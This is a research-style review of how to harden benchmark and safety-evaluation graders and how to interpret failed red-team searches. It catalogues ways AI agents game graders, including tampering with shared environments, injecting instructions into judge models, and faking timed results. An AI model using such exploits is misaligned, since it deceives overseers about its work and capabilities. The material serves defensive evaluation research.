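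Training can also narrow the range of attacks an attacker tries. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observes that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a few strategies, and they used several defenders partly to prevent this.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much an attacking model's attacks narrowed during training. In three separate runs, the attacker trained against a defending model that was also learning. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and a program measured how much they differed in meaning. By the end, the attacks were 37% to 39% less varied than those of the untrained attacker. Over the same period, the share of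 requests on which the first attack worked against a fixed copy of the defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

Such an attacker's success rate keeps rising while it explores less. If it then fails against a repaired evaluation, its last thousand attempts may have been versions of a few ideas. Tava used small models and chose its stopping point after seeing some of the results. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so the loss of variety may depend on how long training lasts. A team can guard against this loss by keeping earlier versions of the attacker and training new ones from scratch.

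### Replacing the search with a proof

With certified robustness, evaluators don't need to judge how strong the attacker is, because a mathematical proof shows that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to obtain such a proof for an image classifier.

The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much, and a label that was far enough ahead will still win.

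The guaranteed distance is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is the probability of the winning label and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. No change smaller than that can alter the answer, whoever designs it. In practice the program estimates the two probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

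On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against any change smaller than 0.5. This number measures the combined change to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this limit by changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or by changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

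The guarantee is therefore narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified distances are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Adding more noise can extend the distance, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Running many noisy copies is slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which makes certified classifiers mislabel pictures by using changes that exceed the certified distance but are hard for a person to notice. The proof remains correct because it does not cover changes that large.

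Evaluations of language models have no obvious equivalent of a small distance between pictures, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of an answer, and two answers with no words in common can mean the same thing. Proof is more useful when it concerns the structure of a system, as with the output filter. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their structure meant that most of the attacks in the test were bound to fail. In these defences, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot change the plan. However, the agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

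### Checking a claim that attacks failed

Where no proof is available, a reader can check several things before accepting that a failed search is good news.

- The same attacker succeeds when testers remove the defence or plant a known flaw.
- The attacker knew how the defence worked and adjusted its attempts to the results.
- The search lasted longer than the same attacker needed to break comparable targets.
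- The attacker was at least as capable as the target, and attackers of other kinds, including people, also tried.
- The scorer could recognise a success that the defence had missed.
- At least one attacker had played no part in training or repairing the system.
- The reported number counts separate campaigns or distinct attacks, with repeats left out.

*AgentShield* (2026) describes a defence that places fake tools and other traps around an AI agent, so that a hijacked agent reveals itself by using them. The paper reports that none of 1,728 adaptive attempts on commercial models evaded the defence. Some of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the defence, which is a strength. But the attempts used only 48 different attacks, each run three times in each of three languages on each of four models, and none of the attacks changed in response to the results.

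Many of the 1,728 runs also did not test the defence, because the attack failed to hijack the agent. GPT-5-mini refused every attack. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 of the 432 runs hijacked the agent, and the defence detected all 43. If all 1,728 runs were independent tests of the traps, the 95% upper bound on the evasion rate would be 0.17%. The 43 hijacked runs on GPT-4o-mini give a bound of 6.7% for that model, and the true bound is higher because some of those runs were probably repeats of the same attack.

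## Attacking and repairing the evaluation in rounds

When an attack succeeds, the team fixes the flaw and then needs to attack the fix. In 2026, researchers automated this cycle for benchmarks that test AI agents. One model looks for an exploit, another changes the grader to block it, and the first model attacks the changed grader. These benchmarks measure programming and computer skills, not safety, but graders of safety tests can fail in the same ways. In two of the studies, researchers also used a stronger held-out attacker to measure what the cycle had missed.

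### One round of attack and repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents: an attacker, a fixer and a solver that does the task honestly. Before the first round, the solver gets up to four tries at each original task, and the researchers drop any task it doesn't pass. Each round then has three steps.

1. The attacker tries to get full marks without doing the work. It has up to three attempts, and before each new one it reads a summary of why the earlier ones failed.
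2. If an attempt succeeds, the fixer studies it along with the grader's code, and edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit.
3. The solver tries the task once against the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the program discards the edit, and the fixer tries again in the next round with a record of what went wrong.

When all three attempts in a round fail, the program labels the task "robust" and stops. It also stops after ten rounds, even if the attacker is still finding exploits. A task can also be labeled "robust" without a failed attack, if the fixer decides three times in a row that the supposed exploit was an honest solution.

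Three failed attacks are weak evidence that the evaluation is robust, since an attacker that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The three attempts also count as a single campaign, because each builds on the last.

Zhong and colleagues strengthen the attacker by letting it read the grader's code for the first eight rounds. They withhold the code in the last two rounds to check the result under real test conditions, which also makes it easier for an evaluation to be labelled "robust" late in the search. When many tasks use the same grading code, a shared store passes each general repair on to the other tasks.

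*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further. The attacker can read the grader throughout, and the search can last up to 15 rounds. Three failures end the search only if the fixer has already made at least one accepted repair. Even then, the search continues if an earlier attempt has earned full marks against the current version of the task, so that a run of bad luck can't cancel that success.

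### Eight classes of flaw

The system that Wang and colleagues used to attack and patch benchmarks, BenchJack, works on a whole benchmark at once. They built it around eight classes of flaw drawn from past cases of gaming, which can also serve as a checklist of what a search has covered:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter what the grader uses.
- The agent can reach the correct answers.
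- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- The agent's answer can carry instructions to a model that acts as judge.
- Loose text matching accepts answers that merely contain the right words.
- The scoring logic skips a check or passes work by default.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have written itself.
- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, looks for each class of flaw and writes an exploit that relies only on what a tested model could see and do. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits passed nearly every task without solving any. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. Shared environments accounted for relatively few flaws but tended to expose every task, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easily someone could game a benchmark.

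Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark once. The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of tasks with a working exploit by more than half. Patches worked least well on benchmarks with a risky design, such as those that ran the agent and the grader in the same process.

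The researchers continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded best. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Other benchmarks would probably do worse, since these four were chosen for their sounder design. The zeros also cover only BenchJack's own attacks. The loop had no solver to check that honest work still passed.

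### Counting the tasks that can be gamed

Zhong and colleagues measured how common the problem was before any repair. They gave three leading models of early 2026 the text of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The attackers couldn't see the graders, but they found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. A model judged whether each passing attempt was a real exploit. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

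For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the count was 13. Zeng and colleagues later reported 47 of the same 89. Both papers describe the same three attacking models, the same 4,848 passing attempts and the same 3,632 confirmed exploits, so the increase doesn't show that attackers had improved. The total number of tasks differs only because some appear in more than one benchmark. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the published dataset of these attacks, lists the overlaps, and removing them reduces the total from 1,968 to 1,860, the figure that Zeng and colleagues use.

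The two papers also agree on 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks. Their counts differ only in the Terminal Bench family, where the number rises from 85 to 171, and neither paper explains why. *Terminal Wrench* gives a third figure for Terminal Bench 2.0, 14 of 89, after a second set of attacks confirmed 331 of 395 suspected tasks. The change probably comes from how the researchers counted, so it isn't evidence that the benchmark got worse or that attackers got better.

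There is sounder evidence that the number of exploits found depends on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two models attack the same 49 SWE-bench tasks with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both models had seen part of the official fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 32.0% of the tasks.

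Rajan counted an exploit only if it gave a different result from the official fix on at least one input. Some of those differences may be harmless. On inputs that the bug report described, the weaker attacker's rate was 8.2% and the stronger attacker's was 21.8%, still more than twice as high.

### What a held-out attacker finds

Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, as both attacker and fixer. They then tested the repaired graders with two stronger models from outside the loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which could see only the task.

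Their first benchmark was KernelBench, where the task is to write faster versions of programs that run on graphics processors. The grader checks each program's output and measures how fast it runs. The researchers compared four versions of the loop.

| Attacker inside the loop | When the loop stopped | Success per attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success per attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop (original grader) | – | 76% | 61% |
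| Can't read the grader, repairs not shared | "robust" at round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Can't read the grader, repairs shared | "robust" at round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Reads the grader, repairs not shared | "robust" at round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Reads the grader, repairs shared | time ran out, still finding exploits | 0% | 0% |

The weakest version of the loop stopped at round 2 because its attacker had run out of exploits. Opus 4.7 then succeeded against the "robust" grader exactly as often as against the original, so anyone relying on the label would have accepted a grader no safer against that model.

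The strongest version had the opposite problem. Its attacker was still finding new exploits when the researchers ended the run after about a day, although both held-out models had been failing since round 8. A loop's own attacker can give up too early or keep finding exploits that no likely attacker would think of, so the team can't judge from its results how the grader would fare against someone else.

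The zeros also have limits. They come from one task, which the researchers chose because all the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grader. Each model made 49 attempts at it, and 49 independent failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also collected the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the grader. This is fair for an attacker that never sees the grader or its scores, as Zhong and colleagues argue, but it doesn't show how well an attacker that could adjust to the repairs would have done.

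Terminal Bench was much harder to repair. On 77 tasks from its first two versions, the repairs lowered the per-attempt success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave the model descriptions of eight published exploits, most of which tamper with software the grader relies on, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The most effective exploit still worked on 73% of attempts, down from 87%, and at least one of the eight still worked on 92% of the tasks.

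This is partly because Terminal Bench tasks differ widely, so a repair to one often doesn't help another. The published exploits also required ideas that the loop's attacker never produced. When that attacker couldn't read the grader, the published exploits worked slightly more often after the repairs (56%) than before (52%). Zhong and colleagues suspect that the repairs added machinery that those exploits could use.

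Held-out attackers are also easy to use up. If one finds an exploit, the team will want to give the exploit to the fixer, and the next version of the grader will then have a repair aimed at that attacker. A fair test of the new version needs a different attacker, so teams that expect several rounds should keep more than one in reserve.

### Isolating the grader or patching it

Many of these exploits work because the grader runs in the same environment as the agent. Zeng and colleagues therefore separate the two before starting the loop of attack and repair. Their program runs a correct solution in a throwaway copy of the environment and records which files it changes. The grader then runs in a fresh environment that receives only files from a list based on those changes, leaving out anything else the agent altered.

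The researchers tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, which is much stronger than GPT-5.6-Luna, the model that ran the loop. Opus 5 had three attempts per task under each condition. They picked tasks that Luna could both solve and game, so the rates don't describe the benchmark as a whole.

| Version of the grader | Attacker sees only the task | Attacker has eight published exploits | Attacker reads the grader | Honest attempts that pass |
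|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Patched in rounds, not isolated | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Isolated, then patched in rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation was far more effective than patching against the published exploits because it removes a whole route of attack, not only the openings that the attacker happened to find. It also did not impair honest work and required no attacker.

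But isolation hardly affected an attacker that could read the grader, because it doesn't fix checks that accept wrong work. If a grader looks only for a file with a certain name, an agent can pass with an empty one, wherever the grading takes place. Those flaws need patches, and patches worked much better on an isolated grader than on a shared one.

The list of transferred files also needs repairs, because it is the only remaining way for an agent to affect the grading environment. The first list is deliberately broad. When the researchers didn't let the fixer narrow it, Opus 5 succeeded on 86.6% of attempts in which it could see the grader, compared with 63.1% under the full method.

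Isolation is harder when the grader must run what the agent wrote. In KernelBench, the grader has to run a program to time it, so Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing to a separate process. After this change and the repairs, Opus 5's attacks never succeeded on any of the 53 tasks when it saw only the task. When it could read the grader, 81.1% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once on 88.7% of tasks. Reporting only the first result would make the grader look secure.

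Which result matters depends on the claim. Zhong and colleagues regard an agent that sees only the task as the realistic threat. That may be right for a private test, but many benchmarks publish their graders, and a developer with money at stake can read them.

Letting the attacker see the grader also affects whether more rounds seem worthwhile. When Opus 5 could not see the grader, its success rate on Terminal Bench fell only from 12.7% to 12.1% between rounds 10 and 15, so a team could reasonably have stopped at round 10. When it could see the grader, its success rate fell from 67.0% to 63.1% over the same rounds, and repairs were still making a difference when the budget ran out.

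These searches were cheap, with the Terminal Bench run costing about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees. The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and then making a single repair, which cost $0.24. With the same checks on honest work, Opus 5 still succeeded on 83.3% of attempts after this repair when it could read the grader. The full loop reduced this to 63.1%, but it also used more computing, so the repeated rounds may not explain all of the improvement.

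One KernelBench task shows why a single repair may not be enough. The attacker first tampered with the stored correct answers. After further repairs, it returned correct results while the grader was checking them and worthless ones during timing. The fixer made the grader check the timed results too, so the attacker computed the answer once and reused it. After a fifth repair, three attempts failed and the program labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another exploit by doing the work on a processor that the timer didn't measure.

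### Repairs that reject honest work

A fixer that has only attacks to block may produce a grader that rejects everything. This happened in Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench run. To save time, they replaced the solver with a stored correct solution, which never used the standard method for submitting custom code. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, and the stored solution still passed. By the end, both the held-out attackers and honest solutions had a 0% success rate.

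The researchers gave the fixer an example of honest work that the grader had wrongly rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks. Honest attempts then passed 98% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed. The last row of the KernelBench table describes this corrected grader. Making the same change to the grader from round 5 raised Gemini's attack success rate from 0% to 61%. The round 5 grader had resisted these attacks only because of checks that also rejected all honest work.

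A solver that tries the task afresh catches more of these mistakes, but not all. On Terminal Bench, a model acting as solver had to pass the task after every repair, yet the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. A single successful try shows only that the grader still accepts one solution. In a task about fixing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. The test stopped attackers from faking the result, but it also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method.

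Zeng and colleagues check each repair in three ways. A reviewing model rejects changes that alter what the task requires, the program replays stored honest solutions, and a new solver tries the task without seeing the grader. In one task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver failed because its answer needed a file that the repair had removed from the transfer list. The fixer restored the file and kept the new protection.

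Without these three checks, honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. The attacker that could read the grader also succeeded less often, on 57.5% of attempts compared with 63.1%. A team that looked only at attacks would therefore have preferred the grader without the checks, even though it wrongly rejected far more honest work.

Rajan found that having a model judge whether a repair works is a poor substitute for running the repair. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official solution. In one run, a model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests. Rajan ran those tests on both the official solutions and the exploits, and confirmed only one repair.

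When Sonnet 5.5 attacked without seeing the official fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were actually that fix. A fixer that blocks one of these blocks the correct answer. So before anyone relies on a new check, it should have to accept a known correct solution and reject the exploit.

### Attacking benchmarks after their repair

Benchmark maintainers now repair tasks on a large scale. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that Terminal Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after users reviewed them, and the benchmark's maintainers have adopted an early version of the attack-and-repair loop for auditing. Rajan examined passing runs from version 2's public leaderboard and found four with wrong solutions. Version 2.1 had fixed none of these cases.

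SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, giving it one attempt at each task without the tests and one with them. Sonnet 5.5 gamed 23 of the 100 tasks. The same kind of attack worked on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal Bench 4.1, and both times the attacker needed to read the grader.

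Rajan also gave an AI agent up to an hour on each of 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results. The agent gamed none of them. Rajan then corrupted correct results in known ways and submitted them to the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong, including one that accepted a table whose key values Rajan had replaced with blanks. The agent had already attacked four of those five tasks and found nothing.

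## What a series of failed attacks shows

Rajan's agent attacked four faulty graders and found nothing wrong, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. A long series of failed attacks is stronger evidence. A short calculation shows how strong, but it is harder to decide what counts as one attack and which attackers the result applies to.

### The upper bound after n failures

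Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, whatever happened to the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, n attempts would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

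| Independent failures (n) | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

The last column shows the "rule of three", p ≈ 3/n. It follows from the equation because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, since a complication not yet seen may still be fairly common. Three failures, the number at which Zhong and colleagues' program can label a task "robust", are too few for the approximation to hold, and they rule out very little.

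The bound is a cautious limit, and using it as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one evaluation has withstood ten campaigns, which gives a bound of 26%, while attackers gamed another in 10 of 100 campaigns, which gives a bound of about 16%. A team that picks the evaluation with the smaller bound will choose the one it knows to be flawed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that being conservative in this way can backfire in later decisions. They recommend instead stating one's prior beliefs candidly and combining them with the results.

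### What counts as one trial

An attempt counts toward n only if it could have succeeded and a success would have been noticed. *GreyZone* (2026), which describes security tests of AI agents, points out that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that the target resisted. If 40 of 299 attempts timed out, the other 259 give an upper bound of 1.15% on the true success rate. Missed successes also raise the bound. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If a scorer missed exploits at the same rate, 299 recorded failures would give an upper bound of 1.3%.

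If a hundred attempts build on one another and all fail, they count as one failed campaign, which leaves an upper bound of 95% on the share of such campaigns that would succeed. Treating the attempts as independent would wrongly lower that bound to 3%. The bound also applies only to campaigns of the same length. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed 277 rounds to break a defence that had barely leaked after 25, so a dozen separate 25-round campaigns could all have failed against it.

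The standard correction for attempts that are merely similar divides their number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each family of similar ones. The correlation ρ is 0 if outcomes within a family are unconnected and 1 if the whole family always succeeds or fails together. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Twelve families of 25 rewordings make 300 attempts but count as about 88, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 3.3%.

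Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula, which assumes whole, independent trials. She recommends modelling the families directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which lets each family's success rate vary around an average. For the twelve families, this model gives a bound of 2.0%. The shortcut is too pessimistic here, but ignoring the families would halve the bound.

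Both calculations need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a search with no successes because every family has the same result. The team has to take ρ from earlier rounds in which some attacks worked, or assume a high value. If ρ is 1, the 300 attempts amount to twelve trials and the bound is 22%. Another approach, which Salako and Zhao (2022) propose for software tests in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, is to build doubts about independence into a conservative bound.

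Tasks can also share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that major design flaws, rather than faults in individual tasks, made almost every task hackable in the benchmarks they broke. An attacker who fails on 100 tasks with the same grader may therefore have repeated the same test 100 times.

### How far an empty search should change belief

An upper bound is not the probability that the evaluation is flawed. To estimate that, a team has to compare how well two hypotheses predict the failures. Kaur does this for harmful outputs, and the argument also works for exploits. Let p₁ be the success rate per trial if the evaluation is flawed, and p₀ the rate if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n failures is

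Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the odds of a flaw before the search by Λ gives the odds afterwards.

Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁. If p₁ is 1%, then 520 failures give Λ = 0.073, and a 50% chance that the evaluation is flawed falls to 7%. If p₁ is 0.1%, the same 520 failures give Λ = 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%. A flawed evaluation with p₁ at 0.1% would survive all 520 attempts 59% of the time.

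For any budget, there is therefore a success rate below which even a perfect record tells the team too little. If the team can afford N independent trials and wants Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ, that rate is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

where r is p₀ divided by p₁. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, Kaur finds that a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Attack campaigns cost far more than prompts. At $500 each, the price in the earlier example of a programming benchmark, $150,000 buys 300 campaigns. These can lower the odds a hundredfold only if at least 3% of campaigns against a flawed evaluation would succeed. To rule out a flaw that is harder to find, the team needs a better attacker or another kind of evidence.

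Kaur's factor of one half comes from safety reports, where a 50% cut in a rate of harm is a common claim. A team testing an evaluation may prefer to compare a flawed evaluation with one that has no exploit. In that case p₀ is zero, and the same 300 campaigns can test for rates as low as 1.5%.

Another of Kaur's results does not apply to exploits. She calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a record with one harmful output. Both records favour the safer hypothesis, because about five harmful outputs would be expected under the riskier one. But a single confirmed exploit refutes the claim that none exists, and whoever has it can usually reuse it. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, note that after a first breach, some weaknesses allow many more with little effort.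 The relevant rate for exploits is therefore how often a new search finds one.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The threshold τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Accepting the evaluation makes sense when

P(flawed) × cost of trusting a flawed evaluation ≤ P(sound) × cost of rejecting a sound one

If L is the first cost divided by the second, this means that the odds of a flaw must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so the search has to achieve

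Λ ≤ τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

In the earlier example, where L is 100 and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. With r = 0.5, reaching τ takes 915 failures if p₁ is 1% and 9,204 if p₁ is 0.1%.

Even odds of a serious flaw may be too low for a new evaluation. Wang and colleagues' exploits passed nearly every task on nine of ten popular benchmarks. A team that started from this result would put the odds at nine to one, which lowers τ to 1/900 and raises the number of failed attacks needed from 915 to 1,351. Repairs and a sound design are reasons to start with lower odds, but the team should state them before it sees the results.

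### Telling flawed evaluations from sound ones

A good attacker can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign reports an exploit when the evaluation is flawed, and q₀ the probability when it is sound. Each campaign that reports no exploit then multiplies the odds that the evaluation is flawed by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one such campaign divides the odds by nine. With a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm at a rate of 0.1% from a risky model and 0.05% from an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without eliciting harm to reduce the odds of a risky model by the same factor. Three campaigns without a reported exploit would meet the threshold of 0.01, and four would meet 1/900.

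A high success rate against flawed evaluations is not enough. If q₀ is 85%, an empty campaign lowers the odds only by a third, and five of them provide less evidence than one of the better campaigns. If both rates are 90%, an empty campaign provides none. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts the difference between the first two searches at two orders of magnitude. Her figures give a factor of about five per campaign, on the logarithmic scale that she uses.)

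A search can report a success against a sound evaluation when the scorer raises a false alarm. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. At that rate, ten independent attempts against a sound evaluation would produce at least one reported success 97% of the time. Checking every reported exploit by hand lowers q₀, the probability of a reported success against a sound evaluation, and so makes a search that finds nothing stronger evidence that the evaluation is sound.

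### Measuring the search with planted flaws

A team can estimate q₁ by running its usual search on a positive control, a case with a known flaw, and recording whether the search finds the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference cases for dangerous abilities but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Without that rate, readers can't judge how strongly a failed search suggests that there is no flaw.

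Suppose a team makes 20 copies of its grader, plants a different flaw in each and runs one campaign per copy. If the attacker finds 18 of the flaws, q₁ is about 90%. If false alarms are also rare, one campaign that finds nothing in the real grader cuts the odds that it has a flaw to about a tenth of what they were. The attacker should not know which graders contain planted flaws, because knowing that a flaw is there gives them a reason to keep looking.

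*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a program that looks for cheating in records of AI agents' work. Outside auditors had already judged 90 of the runs and found cheating in 11. The program flagged 10 of those 11. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, since a program that detects only 64% of cheating would still catch at least 10 of them 5% of the time. The program missed the other run because the record did not include the script the agent used to prepare its training data. Scoring the run a second time gave the same verdict.

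Attackers can have blind spots. If an attacker always finds nine flaws out of ten and never finds the tenth, its first empty campaign lowers the odds that a flaw exists tenfold, and later ones don't lower them further. Kaur's formula treats each campaign as a new chance to find any flaw, so after five empty campaigns it would give odds 100,000 times lower. A team can look for blind spots by running several campaigns on each planted flaw and checking whether the attacker misses the same ones every time.

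Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested this with eight fuzzers, which are programs that search for bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs. Over more than 733,000 hours of processor time on 16 programs, the fuzzers typically found artificial bugs sooner than natural ones. If an attacker finds 90% of planted flaws but only 30% of real ones, a campaign that finds nothing lowers the odds that a real flaw exists by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the factor of 10 implied by the planted-flaw rate.

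Old exploits make more realistic controls. A team can restore a grader to its state before a repair and see whether a new attacker finds the flaw. But these flaws are probably easier to find than the ones that remain, because someone has already found them and an attacking model may have read about them in training. Other flaws can't be planted because they are present from the start. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a proposal to build detectable opportunities for cheating into test environments, but notes that a model can always invent a reference when asked to support a claim.

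A detection rate measured on controls usually overstates how often an attacker would find the flaws that matter. The same is true in tests of dangerous skills if the tested model hides an ability that the reference model shows. A low rate is easier to interpret, because if an attacker misses half of the planted flaws, one or two campaigns that find nothing cannot support a strong claim.

### Failure-free testing of critical software

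Engineers have long used the same bound for software whose failure could kill people. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a computer shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000. If none of the 5,000 tests produces a failure, the formula supports that claim with just over 99% confidence.

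*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions for such a calculation. The tests must have the same mix of emergencies as real operation, their outcomes must be independent, and the testers must be able to recognise a failure. A reactor protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. It normally starts each test from the same state, and the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down. If it fails a test, engineers correct the software and start testing again from scratch. A repaired evaluation should also be retested from scratch, because an attack that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

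Stricter requirements quickly become impossible to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

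In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion for an observer with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. In red-teaming, 1,000 hours of failed attacks would therefore leave an even chance that the same kind of search finds an exploit within the next 1,000. A more confident prediction has to rest on other evidence. For example, engineers who claim even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed that claim before testing.

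Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so stricter safety targets required separate mechanisms. A laboratory can likewise avoid needing such high reliability from one evaluation by basing a release on several evaluations and safeguards. It should not simply multiply their failure rates, however. Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and evaluations built by similar people with similar tools may well share flaws.

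Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. More of the doubt now concerns whether the test equipment works and whether it would recognise a failure. Automated red-teaming has a similar problem, because thousands of attempts make the sampling error small but do not reduce the scorer's errors. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, since what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence available.

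### Attacks that the search did not contain

Attackers can change their methods after a system passes its tests, whereas the emergencies that a reactor's computer must handle stay the same. Let Q be the distribution from which the search drew its attacks, and P the distribution of the next attacker's attempts. A run of failures limits the average success rate under Q. But successful attacks might make up one in a million attempts under Q and almost all attempts under P, and the search would very probably still have found none. Without the linking assumption that Kaur calls for, a run of failures under Q therefore puts no limit on the success rate under P. More trials do not help, because they also come from Q.

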